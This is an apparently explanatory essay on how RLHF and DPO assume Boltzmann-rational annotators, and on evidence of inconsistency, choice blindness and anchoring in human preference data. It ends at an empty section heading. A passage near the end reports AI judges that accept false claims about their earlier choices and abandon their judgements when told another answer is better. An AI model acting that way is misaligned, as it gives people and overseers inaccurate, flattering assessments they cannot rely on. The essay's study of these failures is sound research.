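# How far human feedback falls short of the rationality alignment algorithms assume

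## What learning algorithms assume about the people who give feedback

Developers train AI assistants partly on human feedback. People compare a system's answers, rate them, correct them or show how a task should go, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to fit. This is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want. Developers use feedback because there are many goals that nobody knows how to write as code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, but most people can watch two attempts and tell which went better. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgement at every stage of modern alignment training, from curating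 data to overseeing working systems, and complain that researchers have barely examined that judgement's cognitive and social properties.

What feedback reveals about a person's preferences depends on how the person arrived at it. Suppose an annotator (a person who compares or rates AI outputs to produce training data) clicks on the left of two answers. If she read both and picked the better one, the click is evidence that she values something in the left answer. If she always clicks left to get through the batch, the click is not evidence of her preferences. If she misread the question and picked the worse answer, an algorithm that takes the click at face value learns the opposite of what she prefers. The click is the same in all three cases, and the algorithm has no access to the process behind it, so its designers have to assume how she chose.

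A learning algorithm's human model is the formula that states what it assumes about how people give feedback. The formula represents what a person wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome or answer a number for how good that person considers it. From the person's recorded choices, the algorithm infers the reward function that would make those choices likely. Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model and how people behave.

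### The Boltzmann-rational formula

One human model dominates the field. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its reward:

P(choose c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

The sum is over all the options, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly choices depend on reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. For three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the formula gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

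For two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the reward difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

When A is better by 1, a person with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time. At β = 2 the figure is 88%, and at β = 0.5 it is 62%. If the two answers are equally good, the person prefers each one 50% of the time, whatever β is.

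Under the formula, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows. At β = 1, a person facing a reward difference of 5 chooses wrongly less than 1% of the time. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that their contractors answer uniformly at random 10% of the time and follow the formula otherwise. With this change, the error rate never drops below 5%, even when the better option is obvious.

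β always appears multiplied by the reward, and this has an awkward consequence. An annotator with β = 2 who thinks A better by 1 prefers A 88% of the time, and so does an annotator with β = 1 who thinks A better by 2. No number of comparisons from one annotator will tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that estimating β takes a calibration task whose reward function the researchers already know. The common practice is to set β to 1 and let the fitted reward absorb the difference. (The zero point is arbitrary too: adding the same constant to every reward changes no probability.)

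### Where the formula came from

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the two-option version in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce based a theory of choice among many options on the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which others are available. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another way to derive the same formula, in which a person perceives each option's worth with some random noise and picks the one that looks best. If the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices are Boltzmann-rational.

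The formula reached AI through inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a person's reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed the behaviour was optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. There are too many to identify the person's actual one, since even a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, their behaviour may not be optimal under any of the non-trivial reward functions.

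Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems. They looked for a probability distribution over routes that matches the demonstrated routes on average (miles of each type of road, number of left turns) and adds as few other assumptions as possible. That distribution makes routes with higher reward exponentially more likely, which is the Boltzmann-rational formula again. They fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On trips held back from training, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' own, compared with 72% for a model that assumes everyone takes the fastest route. This is decent evidence that the formula predicts what professionals do at a familiar task, but weaker evidence about what the drivers wanted, because the study had no independent measure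 of their preferences to check the fitted reward weights against.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues brought the two-option version into deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to compare them. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the approach to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

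### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as one kind of choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a single human model can serve for most forms of feedback. They call a piece of feedback a "reward-rational choice" if an algorithm can treat it as a Boltzmann-rational choice from some set of options. This requires specifying the options the person was choosing among and a rule, which they call the grounding, that maps each option to a behaviour with a reward.

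| Feedback | Assumed options | Behaviour that gets the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every behaviour the person could have shown | The behaviour itself |
| Correction (pushing a robot's arm) | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the corrected point |
| Switching the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the path as planned |

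The running example is a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. Someone compares a path over the rug with a path around it, both ending at the goal, and picks the path around it. That choice rules out every reward function under which crossing the rug is good, but reveals nothing about the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug reveals more, because the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. A correction reveals about as much about the rug as a demonstration does, but nothing about the goal, since every possible correction would still have ended there.

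The algorithm's inference therefore depends on which options the person rejected. In a comparison the rejected option is on the screen, but for a demonstration or a correction the algorithm's designers have to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. The algorithm combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid only if each choice is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. This condition fails if, for example, an annotator's tenth answer depends on her ninth.

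They also offer a justification for the formula. If all we know about a person is that their average reward is within some margin of the best available, the description of their choices that assumes the least beyond that is Boltzmann-rational, with a wider margin giving a lower β. This is a good reason to use the formula when we know nothing about how people go wrong, but the argument no longer singles out the formula once we know something about their errors.

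### How RLHF and DPO use the formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human judgements and then trains the AI system to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, divide the usual procedure for language models into three phases:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples of the task, such as well-written answers to questions.
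2. The tuned model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and annotators pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good an answer is, so that the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 makes the annotators' picks as likely as possible.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward, minus a penalty for drifting from where it started.

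The loss in the second phase is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the annotator chose. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's.

Let λ stand for optimisation pressure, meaning how far training pushes a system towards high reward and away from its starting behaviour, and let the weight of the penalty in the third phase be 1/λ. (Rafailov and colleagues write this weight as β, but it doesn't measure anyone's rationality.) The best possible model then gives each answer its original probability multiplied by exp(λ · reward), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their predicted rewards differ by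 1, the one with the higher reward becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1, and about 148 times as likely at λ = 5.

The confusion between β and the scale of the reward affects training. A reward model fitted with β set to 1 learns the annotator's reward multiplied by their actual β, so the exponent in the trained system is λ · β · reward. Annotators' carelessness therefore weakens training even when it fits the formula perfectly, exactly as if they had cared less about the difference between the options.

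Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the equation for the best possible model and solved it for the reward. An answer's reward comes out as 1/λ times the logarithm of how much more likely training has made the answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a comparison share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other:

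P(A over B) = σ( (1/λ) · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))] )

Here σ is the logistic function, π(A) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it. DPO adjusts π to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible under this expression. It removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but its loss still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

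RLHF is now only one part of a language model's later training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training mainly affects style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where there is no answer key to check for an annotator's mistakes.

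### How developers collect preferences in 2026

Most developers of leading models buy comparisons from specialist vendors with professional workforces. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches and puts the price of a smaller contract at around $500,000. He says buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than the late ones. Developers want comparisons between answers from their own current model, since answers from other models are less useful for training. An annotator usually sees two answers and marks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Some scales have an even number of steps, which rules out ties. Training commonly uses only which answer the annotator preferred and ignores how strongly.

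Many teams replace some or all of the human comparisons with judgements from another AI model, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix those companies use. According to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Claims about annotators' behaviour therefore rest mainly on research datasets.

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators read pairs of long research reports side by side, had to choose one, and typed their main reason. These reasons were used only for quality control, not for training. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two people with a graduate degree in the subject and two ordinary crowdworkers judged every comparison. The dataset also records how long each person took and whether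 their preference was clear or slight. To imitate normal practice, the paper's experiments trained on one of the four judgements, chosen at random.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference shows up only as a frequency, so a split of 88 to 12 means a stronger preference than a split of 73 to 27. When each pair is judged only once, there is no split to observe, and the reward model has to infer strength from how judgements, usually made by different people, vary across similar pairs. It can't distinguish one person's wavering from a disagreement between two people who are each sure.

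*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that the InstructGPT team screened out, at least provisionally, candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The "person" whose reward function the algorithm recovers is a composite of many annotators, chosen partly because they agreed with the researchers.

### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, and it enters this subject in two unrelated places.

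*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) describes an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and updates it with every observed action. Suppose the algorithm starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the person values A 1 unit more than B, or B 1 unit more than A. If it assumes the person's rationality, β, is 1, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73% after the person chooses A once, and to 95% after three such choices. If it assumes β = 0.5, three choices raise the probability to only 82%. The assumed rationality determines how much each piece of evidence changes the probabilities, and an algorithm with the wrong human model can assign steadily higher probability to the wrong reward function.

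Some algorithms assume that people weigh evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose an annotator thinks a medical answer is 50% likely to be correct, then finds a passage that is three times as likely to turn up if the answer is right as if it is wrong. A Bayesian annotator would raise her estimate to 75%. She may still be wrong, but only because her evidence was thin or misleading, and an algorithm with access to the same evidence could account for that.

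Whether a learning algorithm is Bayesian doesn't determine whether it models the person as Bayesian, or vice versa. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm is Bayesian, but it doesn't model the expert's beliefs. It assumes that the expert chooses actions based on their true long-run value, as if the expert knew how the world works, and that the expert's way of acting never changes with experience. An ordinary RLHF reward model is Bayesian in neither sense. Training produces one best-fitting reward function and treats each choice between answers as a noisy measure of their value, without modelling what the annotator believed about them.

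### What the assumption buys

Researchers who use the Boltzmann-rational formula do not generally think it is true. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call the assumption that humans are noisy but unbiased plainly wrong, and say that researchers use simple human models mainly to keep the learning problem tractable. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for algorithms that learn from preferences, uses the Bradley–Terry model for its learner but acknowledges that this may lead to poor inference when the teacher's irrationality is unknown.

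The first assumption is that people have stable preferences. The formula represents these with a single reward function that exists before anyone asks about it and doesn't change during the questioning. Kaufmann and colleagues contrast this with psychological research in which people construct preferences as they are questioned, so the method of asking shapes the answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that many annotations express no real preference.

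The formula's only inputs are β and the rewards of the options, so the wording of the question, the order of the answers, the previous item and the time of day cannot affect the choices it predicts.

The formula also assumes that the set of options is known and that each option is distinct. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose answer A or answer B, and someone adds a near-copy of A. The formula gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, so the chance of choosing an A-like answer rises from 50% to 67%. A person who was choosing between two approaches would still choose an A-like answer 50% of the time.

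The largest benefit of assuming that errors are random is that they average out as one collects more data. Random errors, such as a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention, are unrelated to the content being judged. Systematic biases push judgments in a predictable direction, so more data does not remove them. Lambert lists several found in preference data, including a preference for long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening.

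The formula accounts for random error but not for systematic bias. Suppose annotators choose by r + b, where r is what they would want on reflection and b is a bonus they unknowingly give to longer responses. Their choices are then perfectly Boltzmann-rational for r + b, so the algorithm recovers r + b instead of r. Testing the reward model on new comparisons will not reveal the problem, because the same annotators or similar ones label those too, and a model that has learned the bonus predicts their labels better than one that has not. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a misspecified human model may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

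## How consistent people's judgements of AI answers are

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research and psychology going back to the 1960s to argue that many annotations express no real preference. How such annotations affect a Bradley–Terry fit depends on what the annotator is doing instead of reporting a preference.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions in successive surveys gave answers that bore little relation to their earlier ones. He concluded that they had no opinion and had answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Suppose annotators have no opinion in 40% of comparisons and choose at random, and in the rest prefer A to B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2 at β = 1. Overall they choose A 73% of the time, so the fitted difference is only 1. The fit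 still ranks A first, but if people have firmer views on recipes than on medical ethics, the fitted reward differences shrink more for medical ethics, and training changes the system's answers less on that subject.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that when people construct a preference during questioning, they build it from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971, people would choose a bet with a high chance of a modest win over a long shot at a bigger prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot. An annotator who does the same with AI answers might pick A in a direct comparison but give B the higher score, and no single reward function fits both judgements.

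Constructed preferences can also distort a fit that uses only comparisons. Suppose answer A is more accurate and answer B is warmer, and an annotator prefers A by 2 in log-odds when she is thinking about accuracy and B by 2 when she is thinking about warmth. If each happens half the time, she picks A 50% of the time and the fitted difference is zero, the same as for someone who is indifferent between the answers. If the instructions mention warmth and she then thinks about it three times out of four, she picks A only 31% of the time, and the fit puts B ahead by 0.8 for the same two answers.

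Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people can make different choices when the same facts are described differently, a systematic bias called the framing effect. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate. If annotators favour answers that use the first wording, the reward model learns to reward that wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that developers can reasonably train on it. They object that the standard formula can't distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone responding to the wording.

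### Inconsistent ratings in two feedback datasets

They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were deliberately borderline.

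Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to ask people the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for near-repeats. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar two lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and that had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

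| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Share of pairs on which the median annotator was inconsistent | 56% | 37% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures don't fit together. If 80% of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 on average to produce a mean of 23.7. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but includes 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683. In that check, 55% of the pairs are inconsistent, which fits the other two PRISM figures much better. But people are very unlikely to have repeated themselves that often. PRISM users see up to four answers to each prompt, so most of these pairs are probably different answers to a single prompt. People have good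 reason to score those differently, so the 56% is weak evidence of inconsistency.

The 36% inconsistency rate for PluriHarms is also too high. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people who scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as they should have.

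The other three pairs give better evidence because, according to the paper, they differ only in wording. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Two requests about finding security weaknesses in an app averaged 48 and 49, even though 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart, because the differences cancelled out, as random errors do. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems averaged 80 and 65, and one person scored them 100 and 0. More annotators would not close the gap between those averages. The gap is a framing effect if the requests are equivalent, but that is debatable because the second mentions maximising power output and sounds more like ordinary engineering.

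In 44 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they couldn't think of a preference that anyone might hold about the content. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and a reader could fairly call that answer either balanced or evasive. Four looked like mistakes, such as a high score for an answer that only repeated the question, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

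These classifications partly reflect how the researchers made them. They treated greetings as content nobody has preferences about, so they predictably classified all 18 inconsistencies on generic content as non-attitudes. They also examined only cases where scores differed, so the 44 cases don't show how often people are inconsistent.

The 44 also probably don't show people changing their minds over time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people rated two answers from the same model together. One of the repeated answers responds to a user's thanks and refers to tips on investing their money, and that answer is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations. Someone who sees two identical answers side by side and scores them 100 and 50 may just think they have to pick a winner.

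In a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% (17 of 29) when their first preference was slight and 74% otherwise. The scale allowed ties, so some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

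Even a Boltzmann-rational person, the standard model of human choice, would show this much inconsistency. Someone who has an 80% chance of choosing A each time makes the same choice twice in a row 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The model also predicts that slight preferences will change more often than strong ones. The changes would therefore be evidence against the model only if they were systematically biased in some direction.

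### Does inconsistency lean towards leniency?

Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score and split the group at the median. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful", they report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests.

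Li and colleagues scored inconsistency by grouping the requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measuring the variance of each person's ratings within a theme. They divided this by the variance of random sets of the same size from that person's ratings. The score does not compare repeated ratings, and a person gets a low score by rating everything in a theme alike. But they chose the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator who distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for methods will look inconsistent.

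Strict annotators may also look consistent simply because the scale stops at 100. Dividing by each person's own variance helps when someone squeezes all their ratings into the top of the scale, because both variances shrink together. It doesn't help when the ceiling affects only the harmful themes.

Suppose a lenient annotator rates five requests in a harmful theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and five milder requests outside it at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. A strict annotator sees the same differences between requests but rates each one 40 points higher, up to the maximum of 100. She rates the requests in the harmful theme at 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and the others from 40 to 80. The lenient annotator's inconsistency score is 0.27 and the strict annotator's is 0.04, although their underlying judgements are equally stable.

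Some PluriHarms ratings are close enough to the top of the scale for this to matter. Two requests about winning children's trust online averaged 86 and 80. The correlation of −0.65 is therefore weak evidence that people who judge less consistently are more lenient. A better test would have people compare the same pairs of requests twice, since comparisons have no ceiling, and check whether those who change their answers are also more lenient.

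The 18.6% figure also seems to add two separate results together. It appears to come from a simulation in which Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28, or just under 19% of the requests. On that reading, removing the less consistent half would reverse about 11% of verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts change when half the annotators are removed at random, which could be a fair number with mostly borderline requests and five raters at a time.

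### Secretly swapped choices

People can also fail to notice when their choice is switched for the option they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

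In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences. After some of the choices, participants saw one answer on a new page, under a heading that said they had selected it, and were asked to give a reason. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer they had rejected. It did not show the other answer or any label that might have revealed the swap.

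Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Three-quarters of the participants never objected. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. When the page showed her the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, she praised it as specific and accurate.

| Reason given after a swap | Trials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
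| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

AI models did the initial sorting of the reasons. They counted a swap as detected only if the participant said the answer wasn't the one they had chosen, not if the participant just criticised it. This may undercount detection, since nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The largest group with an identifiable reason justified their original choice, so they still had some memory of it.

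The result shows that people monitor their own choices poorly, but not that 91% of ordinary preference labels are wrong. Wu swapped the answers after participants had clicked, when a normal annotation system would already have stored the click. An undetected swap would corrupt the training signal, as Wu claims, only if the system recorded the swapped answer or the swap influenced later choices. Earlier studies did find that swaps influenced later choices of faces and later political attitudes. Wu's finding matters more for procedures that rely on annotators' explanations. Some teams ask for a written reason as a quality check, but a fluent reason is poor evidence that the annotator had it in mind when choosing.

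Participants in the study also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This figure is more informative about ordinary labels than the previous one, but it combines individual carelessness with real differences of opinion, and the study can't separate them. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately flipped labels, but that doesn't measure how often people get labels wrong.

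### Where people's judgements are stable

People agree very closely on some tasks. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, and they agreed on 99% of 400 cases. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.97. A model that small makes plenty of obvious mistakes, so its answers were probably easier to judge than two good answers from a modern assistant.

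Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every case has the same answer. In another part of *PairPref*, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but two people who accepted everything without reading it would have agreed at least as often, and Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was zero.

Several studies report that average judgements are highly reproducible. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how AI answers incorporate advertising and randomly split the data in half many times. The two halves gave almost the same results, with a reliability of about 0.97. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new people rated 30 items from the original study, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. The correlation was still 0.97 when another 30 people answered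 a slightly reworded question.

These figures describe groups, and the individuals in them may be far less reliable. If any two people's ratings correlate at only 0.5, the averages of two groups of 30 will still correlate at about 0.97, because random errors cancel. A bias that everyone shares doesn't cancel, so the averages can be highly reproducible and still biased. RLHF datasets often contain one judgement per comparison, so the quality of each label depends on how reliable individuals are.

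Agreement seems to depend heavily on how clear the task is. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, reran text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with three doctoral students, 165 crowdworkers and 13 language models, all using the same instructions. The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the crowdworkers and the models. Clarifying a vague set of instructions made the human coders agree more with each other and with the models. This suggests that some inconsistency comes from unclear instructions and that developers can reduce it by writing clearer ones.

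### Repeated items, comparisons and AI judges

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers show annotators some items twice. In the cheapest version, 5–8% of each person's items are repeats, and each person sees 15 to 20 of them. At least 20 other items separate the two showings. This version adds about 5% to the cost. Pooled across annotators, the repeats would give developers a useful estimate of how noisy a dataset is, which they mostly lack today.

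Twenty repeats are too few to judge an individual annotator, however. An annotator who would repeat 68% of her choices in the long run could easily repeat from 48% to 88% of them in a sample that small. Repeats also don't reveal stable differences in how annotators interpret the criteria. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent while judging different things. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet shown that filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models.

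Another option is to ask for comparisons instead of scores. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with practising lawyers. An AI model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored some answers against a detailed rubric and compared others in pairs, and the researchers used each method to rank the answers to each task. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubric scores, and comparisons took less than half the time.

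This is good evidence for comparisons, at least with the rubrics supplied and when the answers are deliberately made to differ in quality. But individual comparisons still aren't reliable. A single comparison favoured the intended better answer only about 67% of the time (54% for rubric scores), and the high correlation comes from combining many of them. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who changed their minds within three days were also making comparisons.

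AI judges are more repeatable than people, but that doesn't make them accurate. Tiwari had two small open models score each answer three times. One gave the same score all three times for 97% of answers, and the other did so for 92%. Their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human average, and were too high by 23 and 10 points. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) also found an AI annotator more repeatable than people at assessing research papers, but warns that a model can reproduce the same bias on every run. Repeating an AI's judgements therefore won't reveal its systematic bias.

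Wu tested how firmly fifteen AI models stuck to their judgements. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and explained its choices. The experimenter then calmly told it that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models accepted it far less often than the human participants did, but they could consult a transcript of their earlier choice and reasoning.

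When Wu had the models first give only their choice, with no reasons in the transcript, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim.

In another condition, the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid data, the median model switched to the other answer 91% of the time. This is a problem for any procedure that asks an AI judge to review its decision after hearing someone else's opinion. It is not an error rate for ordinary training labels, which an AI judge usually gives once, with nobody arguing. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

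More capable AI judges can match careful people on some tasks. Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with the doctoral students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than crowdworkers did. They suggest running several models on the same texts, sending the texts on which the models disagree to human reviewers, and using those cases to clarify the instructions. This directs human effort to ambiguous texts, where labels are least stable, but it misses texts that all the models get wrong in the same way.

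## Anchoring on suggestions and fatigue during annotation

An annotator's answer can depend on what she saw just before answering and on how long she has been working, but the Boltzmann-rational formula leaves out both factors.

Anchoring is a bias in which people's judgements shift towards a value or label they have already seen. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question.

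Ordinary annotation work also contains anchors. In pre-annotation, software fills in a label proposed by an AI model and asks the annotator to correct it. Some software shows her an earlier rating. Even without either, she may compare each item with the one she just judged. Anchoring differs from deference, in which she accepts the model's answer because she believes it is more likely to be right than her own, since she can be anchored without that belief.

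Suppose an annotator with β = 1 prefers B to A by 1, so she picks A 27% of the time. Suppose also that marking an answer as suggested adds 2 to the log-odds that she picks it. If the software always marks A, she picks A 73% of the time, and the fitted rewards put A ahead by 1. If it marks A or B at random, she picks A 39% of the time, and the fitted rewards still put B ahead, but by only 0.45. Anchors unrelated to the content mostly weaken the signal, while a model's suggestions can push every annotator towards the same mistakes.

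### Labels suggested by a language model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured anchoring on suggestions in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to tag 200 quotes from New Yorkers' conversations about Covid vaccines with themes such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people tagged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a plain list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the form.

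Without suggestions on screen, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. With suggestions on screen, the majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the format. If people kept the suggested labels they would have chosen anyway, the suggestions changed the majority's choice on roughly 70–80% of the rest. All five annotators agreed on 8% of the suggested labels in the control group and on 38% when the software highlighted them in advance. A developer who uses agreement as a quality check would take that increase as an improvement.

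The labels clearly changed when annotators saw GPT-4's list of suggestions. A majority of the unaided annotators applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while a majority of those who saw the list applied it to 19. Some of this change may have been an improvement, since the task was tedious and ambiguous, the unaided annotators often disagreed, and a suggestion could remind someone of a theme they had overlooked. The experiment can't separate useful reminders from anchoring, because it had no correct answers to compare with and no deliberately wrong suggestions.

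The clearest harm is to evaluation. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against human labels using F1, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 raised that model's score from 0.44 to 0.79. Annotators didn't work faster with suggestions, but most of the assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers.

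### How much weight people give to advice

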